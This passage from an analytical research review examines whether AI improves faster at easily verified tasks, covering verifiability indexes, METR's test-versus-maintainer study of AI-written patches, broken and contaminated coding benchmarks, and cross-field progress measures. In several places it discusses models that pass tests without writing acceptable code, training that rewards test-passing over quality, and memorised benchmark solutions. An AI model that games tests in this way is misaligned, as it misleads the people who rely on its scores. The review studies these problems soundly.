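Mental health counsellors and family therapists are also in the high-RL, low-exposure group, which is odd because psychotherapy outcomes are the paper's example of work that professionals judge differently. This is probably because physical tasks lower the median occupation's score to about 29. The counsellors scored only 5 to 7 points above that, while tasks that pass the physical test average 52.

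### Does the index already assume the answer?

The prompt includes the claims that RL is a primary driver of gains in language models, that it works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes, and that AI will improve disproportionately at tasks with high scores. The model therefore has the verifiability thesis in its input before it rates anything. The prompt also covers methods that developers could plausibly achieve within five years, which may lead the model to extrapolate from recent progress. And any model released in 2026 was probably trained on a lot of text about AI's success at programming. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average score of any group, at 56.

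This is all fine for an index meant to forecast automation. But if AI turned out to be improving fastest at the tasks with the highest scores, the rater's existing beliefs about AI could explain part of the match.

To test the index's stability, Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the ratings with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The three models' scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks and about 0.97 across occupations. Much of this agreement comes from the test of whether a task is physical. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that two models would correlate at about 0.80 if they agreed perfectly on which tasks were physical and gave unrelated scores to the rest. Their ratings of how suitable digital tasks are for RL must therefore correlate at considerably less than 0.87.

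The outside comparison was with the exposure measure, which rates whether a language model can at least halve the time a task takes. That is a judgment about what AI can do, so agreement with it would not show that the index measures verifiability. The index's correlation with exposure was 0.91 across all occupations but only 0.38 among digital tasks, and −0.10 when people had made the exposure ratings. The index therefore isn't a copy of existing ideas about what AI can do. It could still be wrong about verifiability, because nobody has compared it with how long people take to check these tasks or how often they get the verdict right. Tomei and Klein Teeselink also leave a comparison with actual automation for later.

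A researcher could adapt the index by keeping only its questions about checking, removing every mention of AI from the prompt, and having people rate a sample of the same tasks.

### Producing and judging

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) rates tasks by whether the worker is mainly producing something or judging it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 19,265 O*NET task statements from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution), and people also rated a sample. In the rubric's examples, entering patient details scores 95, composing original background music 88, inspecting welds 12 and deciding which grant proposals to fund 5.

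Gan took several precautions that a verifiability study should copy. The task statements date from November 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the model wasn't given the occupation titles. It scored AI's ability to do each task in a separate run with a separate prompt, so neither score could influence the other. Among white-collar occupations, the two scores correlated at −0.35, so the execution score isn't simply a measure of AI ability.

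Four people then scored a random sample of 200 statements without seeing the model's scores or one another's. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four. Even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.89, because the average was noisy. Gan also left out each person in turn and compared how well that person and the model predicted the average of the other three. The model did better in all four cases, with a mean correlation of 0.78 against 0.63.

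The people disagreed a good deal. Two of them typically differed by 24 points on the same statement, and one person's average was 55.5 while another's was 74.3. The reliability of a single person's score was 0.48, where 1 would mean no disagreement. The reliability of an average of n people follows from the reliability r of one:

R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Gan found a reliability of 0.79 with four raters, and it would take ten to reach 0.90. Ratings of verifiability might be more or less consistent than this, but a study that used one or two raters per task would risk putting many tasks in the wrong order.

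Gan's score is not a measure of verifiability. Entering patient details and composing music are both execution, but a colleague can check the first against a form, whereas the quality of the second is a matter of taste. Another quantity in the paper comes much closer. Gan lets m stand for the share of checking that a machine can do at any scale. When human checkers can't keep up, the share of work that gets checked is

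m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

where V is the human time available for checking, G is the number of pieces of work and κ is now the time a person needs for each one. Suppose m is 0.2 and people have time for half of the rest. Then 60% of the work gets checked. If the volume doubles, this falls to 40%, but if m is 1 it stays at 100%. Since RL produces attempts in enormous numbers, m is close to what a test of the thesis needs. Gan defines it but doesn't estimate it for individual tasks.

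A rating has to specify whether m covers the checks people could make or only the ones they do make. In one of Gan's examples, reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, read papers that report benchmark results but don't rerun the experiments. Gan therefore treats m as close to zero there, even though a machine could repeat some of those experiments.

### What agents can automate and what people can check

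Catalini and colleagues' theory includes two kinds of measurability, only one of which is useful for testing the thesis. Agent measurability is the share of tasks that an AI agent can do for less than a worker's wage. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, so more tasks become measurable in this sense as AI improves. Agent measurability is not useful for testing the thesis because AI would do well at these tasks almost by definition.

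Human measurability is the share of tasks whose results a person can check at an acceptable cost. In the theory, the cost of checking is

cost = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the delay before the truth comes out and S is the expert's experience. Experience reduces the time needed but raises the wage. If one expert has twice the experience of another and earns three times as much, the check costs 50% more. The formula charges for the whole delay, because the expert remains responsible for an undetected error throughout it. A slow outcome therefore makes checking expensive even if reading the work takes an hour.

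This cost has the advantage of not depending directly on what AI can do. But a task counts as humanly measurable only if the cost is below a budget, which can depend on what the task is worth. If checking costs $500 for each of two tasks, one worth $10,000 and the other $100, only the first would count, although both are equally hard to check. Commercial value also attracts AI developers, so this definition would build a confounder into the measure. A researcher would do better to use the cost of checking itself. Catalini and colleagues don't rate any actual tasks.

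### Verifiability changes over time

In Catalini and colleagues' theory, once a program can run a check, as with a unit test, the check counts as execution and no longer as human verification. The boundary between the two therefore moves whenever someone invents a better test.

An answer key can make a task much easier to verify, so the same problem can be easy to check in training but hard to check in use. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post on training and search, points out that without the key, a competition mathematics problem is nearly as hard to check as to solve if the checker sees only a final answer. Training can reuse the key, so one that takes two hours to write and marks 10,000 attempts requires about 0.7 seconds of human time per attempt. For a client who needs one new problem solved once, writing the key would take the full two hours.

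AI systems are now making some of these tools themselves. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an automated judge, built by experts, that checks whether an AI system has completed a task on a computer. The judge agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. It wrongly approves almost no failures, whereas two earlier judges wrongly approved at least 45% and 22% of them. An AI agent set to build such a judge reached 70% of the quality of the experts' version in 5% of the time, though it struggled to find the most important design decisions.

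This is a serious problem for anyone who rates tasks today and compares the ratings with past progress. Suppose that in 2022 two kinds of office work were equally hard to check, and AI then improved much faster at one of them for unrelated reasons. By 2026 the improved models could write good checks for that kind of work. A rater in 2026 would call it easy to check, and the data would appear to support the thesis even though the progress came before the work was easy to check.

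Ratings therefore need a date and a list of permitted tools. Raters might judge what a competent professional could check with the software available in January 2022, without an answer key or a prepared test suite. Rating the same tasks again with 2026 tools would show which ones had become easier to check. Putka and colleagues recommend updating measures of AI's impact regularly, which makes sense for describing the labour market, but researchers testing the thesis would also need to keep the old versions.

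### Three tasks on every measure

The measures can rank the same tasks differently. The figures below are invented but plausible ratings of three tasks: writing a function that sorts a list, writing a legal memo on whether a client can end a contract, and recommending a diet for long-term health. The ratings assume each task is done once, with 2022 tools and nothing prepared in advance.

| Measure | Sorting function | Legal memo | Diet recommendation |
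|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do | 20 minutes | 10 hours | 15 minutes |
| Time to check thoroughly | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 2,000 hours of staff time for a trial |
| Checking time divided by doing time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8,000 |
| Agreement among blinded experts (kappa) | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy of a ten-minute check (J) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Delay before the outcome is known | Seconds | 2 years, or never | 10 years |
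| Rating from a description (1 to 10) | 9 | 5 | 3 to 7 |

The sorting function is the easiest to check on every measure except the ratio of checking time to production time, which is lowest for the memo because it takes so long to write. That result depends on which tools are permitted. If a test suite already exists, checking the function might take one second, and its ratio would fall from 0.5 to less than 0.001.

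The memo and the diet switch rank more than once, depending on the criterion. Dietitians agree with one another more than lawyers do because they follow the same guidelines. But their agreement mostly shows whether a recommendation fits those guidelines, and a ten-minute review can't show whether it will improve anyone's health. Lawyers may disagree about how much risk the client should take, but many of them would notice within ten minutes that a memo had missed an important statute.

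The memo is easier to verify than the diet when rated by delay, unless the dispute never reaches a court and nobody learns whether the advice was right. A rating based on a task's description depends on what the rater thinks the goal is. A diet recommendation can be checked with a scale if the goal is for a patient to lose weight in three months, but checking it may take decades if the goal is a longer life.

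A researcher who chose among these measures after seeing the results could therefore rate legal work as either easier or harder to check than dietary advice. Researchers need to choose a main measure in advance, and the accuracy of a check with a fixed budget is the best choice for testing the causal view that AI learns faster when the reward is cheap and reliable. This measure combines cost and accuracy in one number and doesn't depend on knowing how well AI does the task. For work that has no thorough check, researchers would have to rely on ratings based on written descriptions. They could first test such ratings against measured accuracy on a few hundred tasks that do have a thorough check.

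## The same work scored by automated tests and by people

Fields such as programming and legal drafting differ in commercial value and in how much effort AI developers put into them, as well as in how easily work can be checked, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of verifiability. Having the same piece of work graded in two ways avoids this problem. For example, an AI system writes a fix for a bug, a test suite scores it, and someone who knows the software decides whether it is good enough to use. Because the fix is the same, any difference between the two verdicts must come from the grading. The person's verdict is an example of holistic grading, in which a competent judge decides whether a whole piece of work is fit for use.

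Open-source software suits this comparison because its projects already use both automated tests and human reviewers to judge changes. A contributor submits a change, called a patch, to a project's repository (its store of code), and a maintainer either merges it into the main code or asks for corrections. Tests check only what the code does, while a maintainer also wants it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and come with documentation.

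### A pilot with 18 issues

METR made this comparison in August 2025 on 18 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from two large repositories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on them without seeing the original developers' tests. It passed those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's patches and found none fit to merge as it stood.

The contrast between 38% and zero is less dramatic than it looks, because 11 of the 15 patches failed both the tests and the review. Only the other four passed the tests and then failed the review. One of these had a fault in its main function, all four included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, a reviewer would reject four in a row one time in 16.

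The four patches still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make them mergeable, about a third of the time the average issue had originally taken. The model had also made decent partial progress on documentation, testing and style. METR suggested that these skills might be improving about as fast as the ones that automated tests measure, but from a lower level, though results from one model were not enough to confirm this.

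### Five models and four maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a much larger study of 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from four Claude models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Four active maintainers reviewed them, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three repositories supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

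The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and weren't told whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The blinding was imperfect, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and some of the human patches were already part of the maintainers' own projects. They also worked without their usual automatic checks, though METR told them the patches had passed a test suite. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, given what the pilot had found.

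To learn how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste. METR divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests. Dividing by 68% corrects for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones they accept.

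Apart from a small side check, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted patches that had failed as rejections. On average, the adjusted merge scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. The published figures imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment.

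Some rejected patches did not fix the issue, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were rejected only for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

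METR also turned both sets of scores into time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Scoring by tests gives much longer time horizons than scoring by maintainers, but the exact values are uncertain. SWE-bench Verified records human times only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and its tasks vary too little in length to fit the curve precisely. The data provide almost no information about doubling times. The 95% interval for the difference between the two scoring methods runs from 158 months shorter under the tests to two months longer.

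### Why the gap in levels is firmer than the gap in rates

Merge scores also improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores in the main analysis. METR repeated the comparison in several ways. In the table below, a positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Analysis | Test score minus merge score (points) | Difference in yearly gain (points) |
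|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in levels appears in every row, and in the main analysis it is nine standard errors from zero. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap remains across that range, from about 18 points at 55% to about 30 points at 81%.

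Counting every patch that failed the tests as a rejection could also exaggerate the gap, if some of those patches were good. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that failed and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would have merged 19% of the failed patches, the gap would fall to about 12 points, which is still substantial.

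The difference in rates is much weaker evidence. The estimate is 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. The interval is too narrow, because it allows for chance in the pass rates but not for METR's choice of models. Restricting the analysis to models that led the field at their release removes only GPT-5, but the estimate falls to 4.1 and the interval widens to about −20 to 28. In scikit-learn, merge scores rose faster than test scores.

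There is also a difficulty with measuring the rates in points. Because METR counted every failed patch as a rejection,

merge score = test score × share of passing patches that maintainers accept

METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted merge rates by about 12.5. After the adjustment, maintainers accepted roughly 55% of the patches that passed the tests. If that share had stayed constant, merge scores would have risen by about 15 points a year, 13 fewer than test scores. The observed difference was 9.6 points a year.

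So merge scores could fall behind by this much even if newer models' passing patches were just as acceptable as older models'. If models were learning to pass tests faster than they were learning to write good code, maintainers would probably accept a shrinking share of the passing patches. These figures show no sign of that, though a moderate decline could easily go undetected with only five models. Even if the share is constant, newer models might be writing somewhat better code, because they pass the tests on more difficult issues, where good code is presumably harder to write.

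### Has the merge rate stopped rising?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew the much bolder conclusion from METR's chart that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a line sloping gently upwards, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a constant rate throughout.

The comparison used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each description to four of the five models, predicts the merge rate of the fifth, and repeats this for every model. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant. These correspond to typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the constant had the smallest error by a small margin.

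With these five models, the constant would probably win even if merge rates were rising at the pace METR's figures imply. Four of the models came out within about seven months of one another in 2025, and the fifth was eight months older. When the method hides the oldest model, it has to extend a line backwards from seven months of data to a date eight months earlier, and a small quirk in any of the four can throw the prediction far off. Suppose merge rates really rise by s a year and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ. For release dates spaced like these, the errors to expect are roughly

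line: 2.4σ²

constant: 1.25σ² + 0.31s²

If σ is 7.4 points (0.074), the line's expected error is about 0.013, close to the reported figure. If merge rates are also rising by 12.5 points a year, the constant's expected error is about 0.012. The constant therefore has the lower expected error even though it is false, and this would remain true on average until the true rise reached about 14 points a year. The reanalysis gives good reason not to read much into METR's upward slope, but it is not evidence that progress stopped.

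Another problem with the step is that Entropic Thoughts chose where to place it after looking at the chart. The step also contains an improvement between mid-2024 and early 2025.

Readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that METR had mixed mid-priced Sonnet models with flagships, and that the data stopped just before a jump in quality that many programmers noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The post concedes that newer models may be better and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. Eight months later, as of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, still contained no repeat of the study.

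### Tests that reject good work

METR's study was based on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Two weeks before the study appeared, in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

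OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was tests that required a detail the task never mentioned. In one case the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In other cases the tests check for features that the task description leaves out.

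The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, so it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. That fits reasonably well with METR's finding of a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 issue in 27, since METR's check was small and a patch that fails a faulty test may have real faults too.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

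METR's comparison is poorly suited to detecting contamination. A model that has memorised the original fix will pass the tests, and a maintainer will probably approve the patch too, because the project once merged it. Both scores then rise, and the gap between them may not change.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. As before, some tests are too strict, but others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers identified insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while AI agents doing a similar review identified it in 4.1%.

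The leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken ones. Tests can wrongly fail good fixes and wrongly pass poor ones, and these errors partly cancel out in the score.

The problem extends beyond programming. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 benchmark tasks for unclear instructions, broken software environments and faulty grading. It reported major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, compared with 38.4% of tasks from professional work and 41.5% of medical tasks. SWE-bench Verified scores rose once the faulty tasks were removed, which implies that the faults there had lowered scores on balance.

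The agent also makes mistakes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently fixed 21 problems in its tasks, and an earlier version of the agent found 14 of them. Only 58% of the agent's findings closely matched one of those fixes. The 58% figure understates its accuracy because the maintainers hadn't found every fault, but the true share of faulty tasks could still be well below the reported share.

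The audit included only benchmarks with a definite standard, such as an answer key or a test suite, so its medical and professional tasks are ones that people thought they could grade automatically. Even so, major faults were about three times as common in those tasks as in mathematics and coding. If this pattern is roughly right, it matters for the verifiability thesis. Impossible tasks lower the highest score a model can reach, so AI could appear to be stalling at medical work when the models had already solved the questions that could be graded properly.

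### Turning maintainers' judgment into a benchmark

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark that scores what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks, partly to specify what a patch would need for them to merge it.

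Programs run the tests on each AI system's patch and check that it doesn't change more than it should. A language model judges matters such as style and design, and no maintainer reads the patch. A patch that fails any criterion classed as a blocker scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

One task is to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination, and the maintainers had made this grounds for rejecting a patch.

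Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws tasks from 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that a reported bug also exists in neighbouring code. The standard may be higher than maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged code.

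Cognition published scores for eight models on both version 1.1 and version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. These differences don't measure progress, because each compares a model with itself on two sets of tasks. Unlike METR's design, they also don't isolate the effect of stricter grading, because the tasks changed too.

The pairs show how much a measured gain can depend on the benchmark. A model that improved from Kimi K3's level to Opus 5.5's would gain 10 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0. In METR's study, the yearly gain was smaller under the more demanding standard. A tougher standard can therefore make progress look slower or faster, depending on the models' level when measurement begins.

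FrontierCode doesn't yet provide a trend to compare with METR's. Version 2.0 is less than six weeks old, and scores from different versions do not form a series. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a guide to the benchmark, lists the versions separately and notes that 1.1 gives zero to any run that consults sources containing the solution.

The closest thing to a trend comes from *FrontierCode* (2026), published by Latent.Space, a newsletter that contributed to the project. It describes a huge acceleration on the easiest tier going into December 2025. If that is right, models began producing many more mergeable patches just after METR's data end. But the newsletter gives no figures for the change, and the threshold effect could make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

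A trend on FrontierCode would still need careful interpretation. Both published measures, the score and the share of patches that clear every blocker, mix tests with judgments of quality, so neither can show whether models are improving faster on one than the other. The 40 hours that maintainers spent on each task also made their standards much easier to check. A developer could train a model against such criteria, and supporters of the verifiability thesis would then expect code quality to improve quickly.

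The gap in levels also appears outside open-source projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them lead its index of benchmark results.

### How far the comparison reaches

Having both automated tests and people grade the same work is a good way to find out whether a test score overstates how much finished work an AI system can produce. Maintainers could merge far fewer than 60% of the patches from a model that scored 60% on SWE-bench Verified. But METR's five models are too few to show whether the overstatement grew over time, which it would have to do to make progress look faster than it was.

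The comparison is also less informative about why the gap exists, because different causes would produce the same gap. The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the quality faults. If so, part of the gap reflects how people used the models rather than what the models could do. Another part may come from training that rewards passing tests and ignores readability, as the causal view would predict.

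The most serious limitation is that every task in both METR studies already had tests. For the pilot, METR selected issues for which the original developers had written tests, and SWE-bench Verified includes only issues that have them. METR suspects that such issues are more clearly defined than ordinary ones. They can also be small; the human patches in the March study changed about 17 lines on average, which an experienced maintainer can judge fairly easily.

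METR therefore compared a partial check with a fuller check of work that is easy to check by most standards. Neither score measures how fast AI systems are improving at designing new software or deciding which software a company should build.

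## Comparing rates of progress across fields and kinds of task

A good test of the verifiability thesis would compare rates of improvement in fields that differ a lot in how easy the work is to check. That comparison needs a unit that means the same thing in every field, which rules out benchmark points.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists its scores next to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, the score rose by 20.6 points, from 37.3% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, where a language model grades answers about health care, it rose by 2.9 points, from 60.5% to 63.4%. These two results would suggest that AI had improved about seven times as much at coding as at medicine. But the gain on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, was only 1.4 points, so if it replaced Terminal-Bench in the comparison, medicine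 would seem to be improving about twice as fast as coding.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The slowdown after 2023 is little evidence about the pace of AI progress, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. On MMLU's harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in a little over a year, but there is no obvious way to convert those 31 points into MMLU points.

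### Putting scores on one scale

Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers, offers a partial solution. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 and a model's ability rises from 0 to 1. On questions of difficulty 0.5, its score goes from 38% to 62%. On questions of difficulty 3.5, it goes from 3% to 8%. The gain in ability is identical, but one benchmark records 24 points and the other records 5.

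The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything in the set, so that a question that is harder for one model is generally harder for the others too. It also assumes that enough models have answered the same questions to put all the results on a common scale. Both assumptions are reasonable within mathematics but much more doubtful across fields as different as mathematics and architectural design.

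Even a well-made scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) built a mathematics index from several benchmarks and scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to match Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Both indexes therefore show a 20-point gain between those models by construction. They can show whether progress sped up or slowed down, but not whether AI improved faster at mathematics than overall during that period.

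Comparing score levels across fields requires similar caution. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scores 170 on the mathematics version of the general index, which is a record, and 164 on the software version, which is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The model's rank therefore differs between the fields, but the six-point gap between its own scores doesn't mean that it is better at mathematics than at software.

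METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, a unit that doesn't depend on which questions are in the benchmark. METR replaces the estimated difficulty b with the logarithm of this time, so an hour of programming and an hour of reading chemistry papers count as equally long, though they may not be equally hard for AI.

Comparing time horizons across fields works only if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. METR found that longer tasks were harder on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but only slightly harder in video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure reflects the benchmark more than the model, because a question about a long film may depend on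 only two or three moments in it. Pay also failed as a measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with how much the job paid.

A doubling time also depends on β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Many leaderboards publish only an overall score, and METR then assumes the value it found in its own suite, about 0.6. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark take people ten minutes and the best score rises from 50% to 80% in a year, which quadruples the odds of success. With a β of 0.6, the horizon has doubled 2.3 times, or once every 5.2 months. If β is 1.2, the same scores mean a doubling every 10.4 months. LiveCodeBench's β, for example, is much higher than 0.6, and METR found that assuming 0.6 made the horizon there appear to grow faster than it did.

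### METR's nine benchmarks

METR's July 2025 comparison is now mainly useful as a historical baseline. It reused nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some record of how long the tasks took humans, and it added data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
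| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Video questions | No meaningful horizon | None |

Computer use means operating a program or website as a person would, often by looking at the screen and clicking. Performance on these tasks was about two years behind the first group but improving at a similar pace. Part of the gap may have come from poor tools. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also had short horizons on the other benchmark, WebArena, where they could read the page's underlying structure.

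These results provide very little evidence about the effect of verifiability, because programs score almost all of the benchmarks. Mathematics contests have answer keys, coding problems have tests and science questions are multiple choice with four options. If all the fields are easy to check, both supporters of the thesis and people who think verifiability makes no difference would expect similar rates of progress in all of them. Horizons can still differ by a factor of 100 among fields that all have automated graders, so something other than the availability of a grader must have a large effect on how long the horizons are.

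Self-driving is the only entry that isn't a benchmark, and it has improved by far the slowest. METR used the average time the car drives between failures. If failures come at random at a constant rate, the car has a 50% chance of completing a drive 0.69 times that long without a failure, so this average is much like a time horizon.

In self-driving, an individual mistake is usually obvious because the driver has to take over, but finding out whether a new version makes fewer mistakes takes a lot of driving. Estimating a failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures. That means 10,000 miles for a car that fails every 100 miles, and a million miles for one that fails every 10,000. Checking therefore takes more driving as the system improves. If AI improves fastest at easily checked tasks, this should slow progress.

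But driving differs from the other fields in too many ways to support that conclusion. The software runs on a computer inside the car, has to react in a fraction of a second, and comes from one company with its own priorities. One slow field isn't enough to tell which of these differences matters.

Computer use was also the only field in METR's data with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether fields where AI is weak tend to catch up or stagnate. It warned that people may prefer to benchmark fields where progress is imminent. Computer use has improved since then. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, with partial credit, on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores can't be used to extend METR's trend without data on how long humans take to do the new tasks.

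### When progress sped up

A sudden change in how developers train models tests the thesis better than a steady trend does. From late 2024, AI companies released reasoning models, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning and write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. If RLVR is the reason AI improves faster at easily checked tasks, progress on those tasks should have sped up relative to other tasks at about that time.

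Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: its general capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to classify data. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, including a straight line, a pair of straight lines and an exponential, and tested how well each one predicted the scores of models released over the next six months. It repeated the test many times, extending the fitting period by one observation each time.

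Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described them best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain, but a single straight line through the whole period did worse.

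Progress on WeirdML V2 had not accelerated, and a single straight line fitted the data best. A program scores this benchmark, so automated grading wasn't enough to produce a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual conditions may be the cause. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on work of that kind.

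That explanation fits two of the views about equally well. People who emphasise developers' effort can say that progress sped up only where companies trained. People who hold the causal view can reply that five attempts leave a model little room to check its work as it goes, and Greenblatt considers such checking the most important mechanism. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so progress on the benchmark may have accelerated slightly without the analysis detecting it.

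Epoch AI lacked the data for the most important comparison, which is between tasks that can be checked automatically and tasks that only people can grade. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-verify tasks "may not have seen the same speedup". If the rate of progress had doubled in programming but stayed the same in a field where only people can grade the work, that would be good evidence that RLVR was the cause, because a general improvement in models should have helped both. If the rate had doubled in both, RLVR would be a poor explanation, unless its benefits spread to tasks nobody trained on. Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks from other fields.

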